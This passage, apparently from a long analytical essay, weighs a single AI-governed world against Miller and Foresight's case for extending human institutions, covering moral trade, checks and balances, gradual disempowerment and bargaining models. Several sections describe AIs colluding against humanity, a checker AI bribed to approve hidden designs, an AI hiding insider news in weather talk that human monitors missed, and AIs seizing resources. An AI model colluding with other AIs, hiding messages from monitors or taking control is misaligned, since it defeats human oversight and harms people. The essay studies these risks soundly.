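| Conservers swap their fertile planets for scenic ones | 1,000 | 1,000 |

After the swap, each group gets about 91% of what it would have had from ruling everything. Philosophers call this moral trade, and it should appeal to someone who doesn't know which group is right. If each group were equally likely to be right and equally likely to rule, a singleton would be worth 550 on average by the correct values, while the trade would be worth 1,000 whoever was right.

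The gain is so large because the groups want different planets. If both cared only about the fertile ones, they would have nothing to exchange. But the settlers might threaten to wreck the scenic planets unless the conservers paid them, which could leave the conservers worse off than if the settlers had never known what the conservers cared about. Moral trade therefore needs rules against extortion and some way to enforce contracts.

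Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* favours making at least some deals early because fair terms are easiest to agree before anyone knows who will have the power, as is also true of sharing the gains from superintelligence. To limit mistakes, it proposes requiring the parties to show they understand the deal, capping the fraction of future resources anyone can stake, and letting people cancel deals that were clearly misconceived when made. Someone would have to decide which deals could be cancelled and make powerful parties accept the decision. Independent powers might agree on a court to do this, but a singleton could do it more easily.

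A singleton could also let conservers and settlers own property and trade with each other. The planets show the benefit of having many owners, but not that nobody should have authority over those owners.

A single ruler might also think less carefully about what is right. Where many groups have power, some will probably question their values, and disagreement may push others to do the same. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) roughly measures moral diversity by the number of people a government represents. Replacing one ruler with a government that represents 100 million people multiplies that number by 100 million. Extending representation to all 8 billion people then multiplies it by only 80. On this measure, a coalition of democracies brings most of the possible gain. But the measure counts people rather than views, and people outside the coalition may hold views that hardly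 anyone inside it shares.

### Whether a singleton could allow correction

Bostrom answered his own worry by suggesting that a good singleton might deliberately keep an "internal ecology" of different societies. People could then leave a badly run region for a better one, and a region with a failing economy could copy a successful neighbour. This would restore several of the protections that independent states now provide.

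The Forethought note discusses how to design such a government because, it argues, the first project to build AGI might become one in practice if AI progress then became fast enough. It favours a project run by several democratic governments, so that if one became authoritarian the others could oppose it. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, so that none could outvote the rest by creating millions of digital citizens. The founding agreement would last only a set number of years, because people would be better at designing a permanent government after AI had helped them think about it. Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, also began under an interim agreement.

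However, Intelsat's members kept their own armies, and a satellite operator could not have ruled them if it had refused to renegotiate. A government with superintelligent AI might be able to rule its members. If the member states could force it to keep its promise, they would still be independent powers, and the government would not be a singleton. Otherwise, they would have to trust its leaders, or trust its AIs to enforce the deadline against those leaders.

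The AIs might be a better guarantee than a politician's promise to step down. A politician can change their mind, but an AI whose deepest goal was to hold a free vote every ten years would hold it. That requires a much more reliable method of alignment than anyone has today. It also requires the designers to get the goal right, since the AI would protect a badly written rule as faithfully as a good one. If its definition of a voter wrongly left out digital minds, they would have no vote anywhere, even if every region had its own laws, customs and economy and people could move freely between them.

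## Miller's argument for extending human institutions instead of replacing them

Miller and his co-authors would rather not stake the future on any one AI having the right goals. In the Foresight Institute chapter on AI, they ask why anyone would replace civilisation with a singleton when they could expand civilisation to include AIs. Their argument has four premises:

1. Civilisation is already a superintelligence, because it combines many people and organisations into something better at solving problems than any of them.
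2. It is roughly aligned with people, because it increasingly favours voluntary interaction.
3. AIs can join it as further specialists under the same kinds of rules.
4. As long as each AI is small compared with everyone else together, it gains more by upholding the rules than by breaking them.

If all four hold, nobody has to work out what a superintelligence should want. The chapter even says that people need not worry about AIs' goals in a voluntary world with many powers. An AI that craves resources is harmless if it can get them only by offering their owners something in return. The chapter presents this arrangement as temporary, needing only to keep power divided until later and cleverer minds can design something better.

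### Whether a society is a superintelligence

The economist Friedrich Hayek did much to develop the idea that a society can draw on more knowledge than any one of its members has. He used the example of tin in a 1945 essay that Miller has cited. If a large mine closes, the price of tin rises. Factories that can easily switch to another metal do so, and other mines dig more. Their managers don't need to know that the first mine has closed. A central planner would have to ask every factory how much tin it could spare, and the answers would soon be out of date.

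The chapter concludes that a framework of simple rules will work better than any intelligent system designed in detail. However, a single ruler need not plan everything centrally. Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022), a blog post replying to the book, points out that some companies give all their staff shares so that everyone wants higher profits. These companies may plan less from the top than others because they can trust their employees more. A ruling AI could similarly let its parts try competing strategies. Hayek's argument therefore counts against central planning, but not necessarily against a singleton.

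Kasparov versus the World, which Miller and Yudkowsky discussed in their debate, was a more direct test of a crowd against one strong mind. In June 1999 Microsoft invited anyone with an internet connection to play chess against Garry Kasparov, then the world champion. Each side had 24 hours per move. Four teenage experts recommended moves, people argued about them on a public message board, and Microsoft played whichever move got the most votes. More than 50,000 people took part and kept the game close for much of its four months, but they resigned after Kasparov's 62nd move. Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into a game.

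Almost every voter would have lost quickly playing alone, so the crowd was much stronger than its typical member. Voting explains only part of that strength. If 30% of voters see the best move and the rest split evenly among five others, each of those gets 14% and the best move wins. But if the best move is so deep that only 1% see it, it loses however many people vote. The crowd found deep moves because a few strong players published analysis that persuaded the rest. One of the experts, 15-year-old Irina Krush, suggested a new idea on the tenth move that led to unfamiliar positions.

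The game supports Miller's view that good institutions can make a group far more capable, but it also shows some limits. The crowd played nearly as well as the best individual player, but today's chess programs are far stronger than either. The crowd's discussions were also public, and Kasparov later admitted reading them.

Civilisation does much better on problems that people can divide up. Thousands of specialists can build an airliner that none of them could build alone. A chess move is harder to divide, and so is a response to a sudden attack, which may need secrecy and a single quick decision. A society of unaided people would probably lose a contest that depends on such decisions to an AI that was far better than any of them at planning.

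Miller and his co-authors expect people to have help from machines, which they predict may eventually contribute more intelligence to civilisation than people do. A civilisation full of powerful AIs could well match a single rogue AI, but its intelligence would no longer be mainly human, so it matters a great deal why civilisation serves people at all.

### Whether civilisation is aligned with people

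Miller and his co-authors argue that people usually agree to an exchange only if they expect to gain from it. Voluntary exchanges should therefore tend to be Pareto-preferred, meaning they make somebody better off and nobody worse off. The Foresight Institute overview of the revised book adds that civilisation has become less violent over time and that health and education have improved.

An exchange can also harm people who never agreed to it. Bayesian Investor gives the example of waste heat from computers. A large enough population of AIs could make the Earth too hot for living things, even if all the AIs' dealings with one another were voluntary. Whether this wrongs people depends on who has a right to a cool planet. The principle of voluntary interaction can't settle that, because it applies only once everyone's rights are clear.

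Slavery shows how much can go wrong when a society gives some people no rights. Between the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries, traders forced about 12.5 million Africans onto ships bound for the Americas. The buyers, sellers, insurers and shipowners dealt with each other voluntarily, and courts enforced their contracts. The two world wars also interrupted the long decline in violence, killing well over 70 million people within about thirty years.

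A defender of the argument could fairly reply that the abolition of slavery is the kind of progress it describes, since abolition gave millions of people the right to refuse. But people have not extended this right to animals, and now kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food. The Foresight Institute chapter calls the treatment of animals atrocious and attributes it to the lack of any voluntary framework between species. It expresses the hope that people can set up such a framework with AIs while people are still the ones building them.

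This concession seriously weakens the argument. Human institutions became much better at serving people over the last two centuries, but farm animals gained very little from it. Bayesian Investor writes, "Chimpanzees are not helped much by a better balance of power among humans." Even cats, which are very good at getting people to feed them, have no say when vets and owners agree to neuter them. Civilisation seems roughly aligned with those who can take part in it and refuse its offers, so people would need to remain able to do both among minds far more capable than theirs.

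### The Constitution as a model for governing AIs

In their Foresight Institute chapter, Miller and his co-authors look to the US Constitution for rules that do not depend on anyone being good. James Madison, one of its main designers, wrote in 1788 that "if men were angels, no government would be necessary". Since officials are not angels either, a government also has to control itself. Miller and his co-authors suggest that Madison in effect saw large institutions as superintelligences and was terrified that their values would not match people's.

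The US Constitution follows what computer scientists call least privilege, by giving each official only the powers the job needs. It also sets institutions against one another, so that the president commands the army, for example, but Congress controls its money. The designers were trying to avoid a tyranny rather than create the best possible government, and Miller and his coauthors recommend the same modest aim for AI. They accept that dividing power slows decisions, but think avoiding tyranny is worth the delay.

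Suppose three bodies each approve 80% of good measures and 20% of tyrannical ones. If one body decided alone, 20% of tyrannical measures would pass. If all three had to agree and judged independently, fewer than 1% would pass, but the share of good measures passing would also fall from 80% to 51%. Requiring agreement is still better if tyranny is much worse than delay.

If one party controls all three bodies and the bodies always vote together, the share of tyrannical measures that pass returns to one fifth. Bayesian Investor argues that the Constitution works partly because politicians are not very good at colluding, and that AIs may be much better at it.

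Delay also protects existing abuses. For decades, senators from the slave states had enough votes to block laws against slavery. About four million people were enslaved in the United States in 1860, and the Constitution had not protected them from tyranny. It took a civil war to free them. Rules that set AIs against one another could fail people in the same way if those rules gave people no secure place.

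### Six ways to keep an agent honest

A constitution governs relations between large institutions. Miller has also studied the smaller problem of how one party can rely on another to do what it asks. Economists call the party that makes the request the principal and the one that carries it out the agent. Miller and Tulloh (2016), in *The Elements of Decision Alignment*, list six techniques that principals use, whether the agent is a person or a program:

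| Technique | With people | With programs |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the request | Ordinary language | A clear user interface |
| Limit the agent's rights | Laws and contracts | App permissions |
| Reward good results | Pay and prices | A score that a learning system tries to raise |
| Inspect the agent beforehand | Accounting controls | Checks on its code |
| Monitor it and give feedback | Reviews and complaints | Bug reports |
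| Rely on its reputation | Trademarks | App stores |

The British bank Barings did not apply these controls to one trader, Nick Leeson, who both made trades and handled the records of them. He hid his losses until they ruined the bank in 1995. If someone else had kept the records, he would have needed an accomplice to hide the losses.

Miller and Tulloh mainly argue that the techniques work better together. Suppose a company lets a program buy its office supplies and pays the program's owner 50 a week. If the program can spend from an account holding a million, the owner could gain far more by stealing than from any reasonable fee. If it can spend only 500 a week, the owner could steal 500 once before the company noticed and ended the contract. An owner who expected the contract to last more than ten weeks would do better by staying honest. The program could still waste the 500 on useless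 stationery, but its owner would have no reason to make it do so.

Several of these techniques depend on the principal understanding the agent. The Foresight Institute chapter describes an experiment by De Witt and colleagues in which an AI had bad inside news about Microsoft that it was not supposed to reveal, but was allowed to talk about the weather. When asked whether to invest in Microsoft, it wrote about clouds on the horizon. Human monitoring would have missed the warning because people saw only a remark about the weather, but another AI worked it out.

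The chapter admits that much of civilisation's stability comes from people being bad at faking their motives, and that AIs might not share this weakness. Limits on rights are more promising, because a program without access to an account cannot empty it, however clever it is. But this holds only if the software enforcing the limit has no flaws and the program cannot persuade anyone to give it more access.

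### Drexler's economy of AI services

Eric Drexler, a nanotechnology pioneer who co-founded the Foresight Institute and developed some of the book's ideas with Miller, has described what a world of specialist AIs might look like. He calls it comprehensive AI services. An engineer who wanted a bridge might ask one service for designs, another to check the loads and a third to price the materials. Each service would aim only to finish its task. Together they could do everything a general superintelligence could, including developing new services, without any of them pursuing a plan for the world.

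In Bayesian Investor's summary, Drexler would use precautions to stop the services from colluding. Different systems would compete to propose answers and others would criticise them, so that a single honest critic could expose a deception. Each system would start a task with no memory of earlier ones and only the information it needed. Bayesian Investor thinks these precautions are affordable, but that a typical developer would not bother with them unless many people were worried about collusion, and gives them a 50% chance of providing enough time to find a more lasting solution with superintelligent advice.

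AI has developed only partly as Drexler hoped. Companies sell it as a service, and a model often starts a new task with no record of the last one. But the leading models are generalists, and the same one may write software, draft contracts and plan experiments. Customers increasingly use them as agents that pursue a goal for hours, with access to files and the internet. The chapter advocates a future in which an all-purpose AI is worth little compared with a network of specialists, but so far customers have found generality very valuable.

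### Staying small and keeping power divided

The argument relies on AIs having an incentive to obey the rules, not on their goodness. If an AI with 1% of the world's power broke the rules and everyone else united against it, it would face opponents 99 times as strong and lose the chance to trade with them. An AI with 40% would face opponents only 1.5 times as strong, and if a third of them stayed neutral, the two sides would be equal. The Foresight Institute chapter accepts that voluntary cooperation could break down if one party grew so large that the rest of the world was not much bigger.

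A few large companies already hold most of AI's computing capacity. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026), a political science paper, reports that AI's computing needs have increased the concentration of capital. These companies still depend on governments, customers and suppliers, so none of them is close to having 40% of the world's power. But keeping power divided enough to keep each party honest will take deliberate effort.

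The historical record of divided power is mixed. The paper recommends studying federations including the Dutch Republic, the Holy Roman Empire and the Peloponnesian League of ancient Greece. The first two lasted for centuries until French armies brought them down, and the third fell apart after its leading member, Sparta, lost a war. Dividing power did not protect any of the three from a strong enough outsider.

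The paper also concedes that the European order associated with the Peace of Westphalia of 1648, in which sovereign states balanced one another, eventually collapsed. For more than two centuries, coalitions fought repeated wars to stop any one state from ruling the continent for long, defeating both Louis XIV and Napoleon. The balance finally gave way to two world wars. This record suggests that a balance of power is better at preventing a single ruler than at preventing war, which might make it a poor choice if the next great war could kill everyone.

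Democracy is under strain even without superintelligence. The V-Dem Project, which measures democracy worldwide, found that 41% of people live in countries that are becoming more authoritarian (reported in Fortune, 2026). *Tearing at the Seams?* (Von Knebel, 2026) cites a study which found that only about a fifth of democracies avoid breakdown once such a decline has begun. Many of the institutions Miller wants to extend are already weakening, and they would also have to take in powerful new members.

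### Gradual disempowerment

Even strong institutions might stop serving people if they no longer needed them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures are fairly well aligned with people mainly because they depend on human work and cooperation. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. People also steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company.

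In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy and pay for labour about 60%. Shops sell coffee because customers can pay for it, and most customers can pay because they work. If AIs did the work more cheaply, workers would lose much of that income. As in Critch's production web, companies that kept human oversight would fall behind those that dropped it. People might still live well while their share of the economy shrank. In a worse case, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy until people could not afford necessities, even as the economy boomed.

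Governments would also have less reason to listen to their citizens. Suppose a ruler collects 100 a year in tax, and workers will stop paying theirs unless they get the vote, which would cost 20 in extra public spending. If workers pay 60 of the 100, granting the vote costs less than losing their taxes. Refusing becomes cheaper once AI companies pay 95 and workers only 5. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. Machines could also replace the soldiers and officials who might otherwise refuse orders.

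Culture has had a similar safeguard. An ideology that ruined the communities that adopted it tended to die out with them, because only people could spread ideas. If AIs can write, share and act on ideas, a harmful ideology could keep spreading no matter how many people it hurt.

Miller would hope that these systems would check one another. Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons for doubt:

- Influence between systems can do harm as easily as good. Tobacco companies, for instance, spent decades using their money to shape both laws and public opinion.
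- Using one system to repair another can shift the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everybody an income, people come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them.
- The same incentives to replace people with AIs would affect every system at once.

Any of this could happen without an AI seeking power, and giving every AI the goals its developer intended would not be enough to prevent it.

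This is a more serious problem for Miller than a rogue AI, because it could happen without anyone breaking his rules. Every contract could be voluntary and every AI could stay within its permissions. People would keep the right to refuse offers, but they might have very little that anyone else wanted. The authors reply that people could still gain from trade through comparative advantage, by specialising in whatever they were least bad at.

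The argument has some historical support. Von Knebel reviewed research on why rulers shared power and found that self-interest explained much of it. Most European laws giving all adults the vote were passed around the time of major wars, when governments needed large armies and higher taxes. Public schooling also appealed to factory owners and states because they wanted educated workers.

He found less support for the idea that armed citizens keep rulers in check. Countries with more guns are not noticeably more democratic, and Libyans, who had 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, still needed NATO's air power to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. Much of this research is correlational, so it cannot show how quickly or widely democracy would weaken if rulers stopped needing people.

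### Whether people could keep their influence

Critics of *Gradual Disempowerment* doubt that everyone would lose power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that when wages disappear, income will go to the owners of capital, who are people. If AIs did earn wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50%. The essay also questions whether the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would compete so fiercely that they lost control themselves, when truthful AI advisers could warn them. It guesses that all of humanity losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

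This is a good reply to the claim that all people would lose power, but it does not help Miller much, because a world in which a few owners and officials control everything is close to what he most wants to avoid.

Ownership may not protect even the owners. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Much depends on whether AIs can hold wealth. If people started with 90% of all wealth and theirs grew by only 4% a year because they spent some of it, while AI-controlled wealth grew by 10%, AIs would control as much wealth as people after about 39 years.

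*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a legal answer close to Miller's approach. It would place AI agents in a form of company, the "A-corp", whose human owners would have little reason to let an AI spend the company's assets on its own whims. It responds to concerns about wider political disempowerment by arguing that people could still vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Human ownership would help with the problem of AI-controlled wealth. But the argument about voting assumes that governments would keep respecting elections once they no longer needed voters for anything else, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

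People might also fight back before they lost much. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only the feedback that makes things worse. He compares the likely reaction to a bank run, where the belief that a bank will fail can make it fail. The expectation of very powerful AI could likewise cause major social conflict before the AI exists. He is right that people would not just watch, but this does not show that they would win. A general strike is effective only while employers need workers, so resistance would probably work best early.

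Slow change would give people more time to organise. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will take decades to transform the economy, as electricity did. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly forty years, until their owners redesigned them around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Those figures predate AI agents that can do a day's skilled work alone, so they are weak evidence of the pace now. Kulveit and colleagues also assume gradual progress, so slow adoption would delay the danger they describe but not remove it.

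The little direct evidence so far concerns individuals and does not measure whether governments or companies need people less. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that could leave users with false beliefs, make moral judgements for them or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Milder ones seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the people giving feedback may have changed. Users also rated the more disempowering conversations above average, which suggests that customer choice will not reliably correct the problem.

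The best hope for Miller's approach may be that institutions can outlast the conditions that created them. *Democracy Isn't Ready for the AI Revolution* describes research on a "protective belt" around democracy, made up of civil society, the rule of law and organised political parties. Norway is encouraging because it was already a firm democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it has remained one. But Norway still needs its people to work, pay taxes and run the state, so its example doesn't show whether a democracy can survive without needing them.

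## Whether many superintelligences would protect people or combine against them

If powerful AIs no longer needed anything from people, people would have to hope that the AIs kept one another in check. Miller and his co-authors expect this to work as long as each AI is small compared with all the others combined. Yudkowsky thinks the AIs would make a deal among themselves and leave people out of it.

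In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines 20 superintelligences with different goals sharing the world with humanity. The obvious outcome, he writes, is that they "cooperate with each other but not with humanity". Fighting would waste resources that all of them want. They could avoid it by studying each other's code and agreeing how to divide the resources, but people could not take part because humans can't reliably work out what a superintelligence's code will do.

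He also doubts that people could use one AI to police another. Suppose one AI designs microscopic machines and a second checks the designs for hidden dangers. Both have secret goals: the designer wants to fill the universe with staples, and the checker wants to fill it with paperclips. The designer could commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves its designs. If the checker can verify the commitment, it has a strong reason to approve them. In a simpler version, the designer hides the code for a new superintelligence inside the design, and the checker can see that this new AI would split the universe between the two of them. People could try to offer the checker more, but they would have to promise a great deal to an AI they had reason to distrust, and it would have to believe that they would keep the promise.

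Yudkowsky and Soares return to the idea in *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, from an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe the plan as building many AIs that nobody knows how to make benevolent, then arranging them so cleverly that people benefit anyway. They doubt that humanity could get this right on the first try, with no chance to learn from mistakes.

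The objection assumes that none of the AIs cares much about people. If a few of them did, people would have the powerful advocates that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein hope for.

### How two programs can trust each other

Criminals who agree to divide the loot can cheat each other, and so might AIs. The Lifeboat Foundation's page on the debate links to a mathematical paper on how programs could avoid this, *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano, Yudkowsky and three others, 2014). The paper studies two programs that play a single round of the game, in which each either cooperates or defects. Each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the usual values are 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator.

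| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

As in the arms race between two states, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so two ordinary players who met only once would both defect and get 1 each. But these programs can read each other's code before they choose.

A programmer could submit a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. If both programmers submit it, they get 2 each, and neither could do better by submitting something else. Game theorists call such a pair of programs a program equilibrium. However, *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that it is fragile, because if one programmer adds a comment that does nothing, the programs no longer match and both defect. A program could instead run the other's code to see what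 it does, but if both do this, neither ever finishes.

Barasz and colleagues used a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, rather than getting stuck with each waiting for the other to commit first, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. The theorem says that if a system of arithmetic can prove that a given statement would be true if it had a proof, the system can prove the statement itself.

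The argument for two FairBots, A and B, goes as follows:

1. If there is a proof that A cooperates, B will find it and cooperate. The same holds the other way round.
2. A proof that both cooperate contains a proof about each of them.
3. So if there is a proof that both cooperate, both will in fact cooperate.
4. The system can prove step 3 just by examining the two programs. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove that both cooperate.
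5. Each FairBot finds this proof and cooperates.

The programs cooperate because they search for proofs of cooperation, even though mutual defection looks just as consistent. FairBot also never cooperates with a program that defects, since it cooperates only when it has a proof that the other program will too. The two programs can use different programming languages and even somewhat different systems of logic, so an AI whose goal is to make staples and one whose goal is to make paperclips could in principle reach the same agreement.

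### Why the proof might leave people out

FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, although it could earn 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues considered this a fault and designed PrudentBot to correct it. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but exploits programs that always cooperate. The researchers defended this with the example of a cold virus, which could have mutated into something worse and didn't, though nobody feels obliged to repay it by infecting their friends.

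A person who cannot read an AI's code can't tell PrudentBot apart from a program that always defects, and so has to treat the two alike. PrudentBot defects either way, because a person who trusts both programs would also cooperate with a cheat, and a person who trusts neither won't cooperate with PrudentBot. FairBot would have cooperated with the trusting person. The mathematics therefore shows that an AI could cooperate with everyone able to inspect it and exploit everyone else, but not that AIs must exclude people. People might avoid this by having an AI read the code for them, though they would need at least one AI that deserved their trust.

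### What the proof assumes

The conclusion holds only if the system of logic is sound, meaning that whatever it proves is true. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) includes this condition in its restatement of the proof. Each program also has to receive the other's real code, but an AI might display one program while running a different one. The search for a proof could also take impossibly long. The 2016 paper extends the result to programs with limited computing power, but this doesn't make the search quick.

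Today's AIs don't fit these assumptions well. A language model consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can prove much about what it will do. Yudkowsky's claim is looser than the theorem, since he expects AIs to reason probabilistically about each other's code. Barasz and colleagues listed probabilistic reasoning as an open problem. They also asked whether their results meant that sufficiently intelligent agents would cooperate in such games, and answered "no, not yet".

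AIs might cooperate without proofs. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* compares them to three suspects whom the police question separately. Two know each other well and can guess what alibi the other will invent, so their stories match, and the story told by the third, a stranger to both, looks like a lie. AIs that understand each other better than they understand people might similarly end up on the same side without intending to exclude anyone.

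The theorem also covers only two players, and a larger group has to agree on shares as well. Suppose three AIs must divide 90, and any two of them can decide how. Two agree to take 45 each. The third, left with nothing, offers one of them 50 and keeps 40. The AI now left out can make its own offer, and this could go on indefinitely, because under any division some pair could do better by agreeing on a different one. Barasz and colleagues left a problem of this kind open.

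This instability could help people if they had a vote. They would accept a small share if the alternative were nothing, which would make them attractive partners, so they would sometimes be on the winning side. But if twenty AIs could settle everything without people, they would have no reason to offer them anything. People's prospects therefore depend largely on whether they still control something the AIs need when the bargaining starts, such as power stations, chip factories or armies.

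### The fear of being next

Miller's side replies that a coalition that robs its weakest members shows the others what to expect if they ever become the weakest. The Foresight Institute chapter makes a related point using the idea of a Schelling point, an option people settle on without discussion because it stands out. In a world of many small powers, it argues, each would expect the others to insist on voluntary dealing, and so would have its own reasons to defend that rule, even on behalf of someone it did not care about.

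In a simple model, several equally strong AIs share the world, and any majority can take everything from the rest. But no AI will join a majority if it expects to become a victim later, so the fear of being next can protect the weak.

- **Two AIs** are safe, because neither is a majority.
- **Three** are not. Two can rob the third, and those two are then safe.
- **Four** are safe. Robbing one AI would take three, and the three would then be in danger from each other, so they refuse to start.
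- **Five** are not, because four can rob the fifth and then stop.

If the pattern continues, groups of 2, 4, 8 and 16 hold together, while a group of any other size shrinks to the next of these numbers down. Yudkowsky's 20 superintelligences would become 16. In the group of four, the other three spare the fourth AI only because they expect that a group of three would then shrink to two. Economists have used similar models to study purges within juntas.

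If people with no military strength are added to this example, the four AIs could rob them and remain equally strong, so each AI would be as safe as before. Fear of being robbed next protects a party whose removal would change the balance of power among the rest. Removing people would not, so this fear would protect them only if each AI believed that any AI willing to rob people would also be more willing to rob AIs.

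#### Where AIs might draw the line

AIs could avoid that worry by agreeing on who deserves protection. The economist Thomas Schelling studied how countries at war settle on limits without negotiating. In an example Goldstein quotes, an island makes a good limit because its shore is the only stopping place that isn't arbitrary. An army that gives up one beach might give up the next, but everyone can see when it crosses the water.

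The ability to inspect code and make binding promises might be a natural boundary between those AIs agree to protect and those they don't. An AI that can do both can join the deal and help to punish anyone who breaks it. People can't, so AIs could exclude them without weakening the protection they gave each other. European states similarly agreed on rules for claiming African territory at the Berlin conference of 1884–85, with no African ruler present. They had fought one another for centuries, but few Europeans seem to have concluded that their own territory would be claimed next.

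It would be harder to draw a line between AIs and people if there were no gap in ability. There may be AIs at every level from today's chatbots upwards, and Foresight's book predicts that some people will enhance their abilities with technology. New models also overtake old ones quickly. An AI that voted to abandon everybody below a certain level might be below that level itself a year later, so it would have reason to prefer a rule that protects the obsolete, and such a rule could cover people too.

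But AIs able to make binding promises could agree to protect every AI that signed, by name, however far it later fell behind, and might leave people out. The precedent argument therefore depends on AIs being bad at making such promises, so that each has to worry about what its partners' treatment of people shows about how they might later treat it. Bayesian Investor raises a similar doubt about the rule of voluntary interaction, which may appeal to people partly because they find it hard to agree on anything more complicated. AIs that could handle complicated rules might see no need for one that treats everyone alike.

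People might still benefit from a society run by AIs. Bayesian Investor points to the Amish, who negotiate lower medical bills because their promise not to sue is credible: any member who starts a lawsuit is likely to have to leave the community. The Amish are doing well in North America, though they could not sustain their culture in Europe. AIs might be stricter partners than American hospitals, and Bayesian Investor wonders whether they would refuse to deal with someone who once missed a deadline by five seconds.

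### Whether AIs would gain more by trading with people

Foresight's chapter also hopes that comparative advantage would give AIs a reason to keep people around, since both sides can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI and a person can each write reports or inspect buildings:

| | Reports per hour | Inspections per hour |
|---|---|---|
| **AI** | 100 | 100 |
| **Person** | 1 | 5 |

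The AI gives up one report for each inspection it makes, whereas the person gives up only a fifth of a report, so the person should do the inspecting. In a ten-hour day the person makes 50 inspections and sells them to the AI for 25 reports. Working alone, the person could have written only 10. The AI would have had to give up 50 reports to make those inspections itself, so it gains 25 reports, which would take it a quarter of an hour to write.

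Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* describes a more realistic case. If a computer can read thousands of scans in the time a radiologist spends on one difficult judgement, it should read scans and leave the judgement to the radiologist. The article accepts that comparative advantage does not determine how the two sides share the gain.

#### When a person costs more than they produce

People also need food, land and energy. Suppose the resources that keep the person alive for a day could instead run the AI for two extra hours, in which it would write 200 reports. The AI would then pay up to 200 reports for those resources. The person earns only 25 for a day's inspections, and would earn no more than 50 even if they kept the entire benefit of the trade. Someone who owned enough land could live on the rent, but someone with only their work to sell would starve, even though both sides gained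 from every exchange.

*On comparative advantage and AGI* says that comparative advantage determines who should do which task, but not what anyone will earn from it. Horses are an example. There were always jobs at which a horse had a comparative advantage over a tractor, but fewer and fewer of them paid for its feed. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960.

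*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, from Am I Stronger Yet?, quotes an optimist who expects governments to prevent mass starvation by taxing the owners of AIs or limiting how much energy AI can use. That is plausible as long as governments still answer to voters.

#### When taking is cheaper than trading

Ownership helps a person only if the AI respects it. In the example, the AI gains 25 reports a day by trading with the person, but would gain 200 by taking the resources that keep the person alive. The AI therefore does better by taking them whenever its losses from weapons, retaliation and lost goodwill would be equivalent to less than 175 reports a day.

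If the AI loses output only once, when it seizes the resources, a more patient AI has more reason to seize them. Suppose it loses 10,000 reports. It makes up the loss in 58 days and gains from then on. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* similarly argues that an AI with a longer future ahead of it would rebel at worse odds. It concludes that trade makes people no safer unless something else already protects them. Countries seldom profit from invading a trading partner, partly because much of the partner's wealth lies in its workers and infrastructure, which are hard to take over intact. An AI that wanted only the land and sunlight would not have that problem.

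Yudkowsky also uses horses as an example in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He illustrates comparative advantage with two countries that trade hot dogs and buns, then points out that the principle doesn't guarantee horses will be kept out of the glue factory. He is right that comparative advantage can't protect people by itself. But it does make peace somewhat more valuable to an AI, which could matter when the AI would have to fight for what it wanted.

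### Bargaining to avoid a war

Even a successful thief loses something by stealing, so a strong AI and humanity might prefer a settlement. Goldstein analyses this with a standard model of why countries go to war. Two sides dispute resources worth 1 in total, and war would destroy part of them. If each side has a 50% chance of winning and war would destroy 20%, each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from fighting. Both are better off with any deal that gives each side more than 0.4.

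The deal can fail if the two sides disagree about who would win. If each puts its own chance at 70%, each expects 0.56 from war. They would need a total of 1.12 to keep the peace, but there is only 1 to divide. Goldstein expects large disagreements between people and AIs because they have never fought each other and might use entirely different weapons. Some people may also insist that AIs can only be obedient tools, and so assume that victory is certain.

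Even with perfect information, an agreement can fail because one side is growing stronger. Suppose there are two periods, each with a pot worth 1, and whoever wins a war in the first period keeps both pots. War destroys 20% of what is fought over. People have a 90% chance of winning a war in the first period but only a 10% chance in the second.

- If people fight now, they can expect 0.9 × 1.6 = 1.44.
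- If they wait, the AI can expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from a later war. It will insist on at least that much, which leaves people at most 0.28.
- Even if the AI gives them the whole of the first pot, people get no more than 1.28 from peace.

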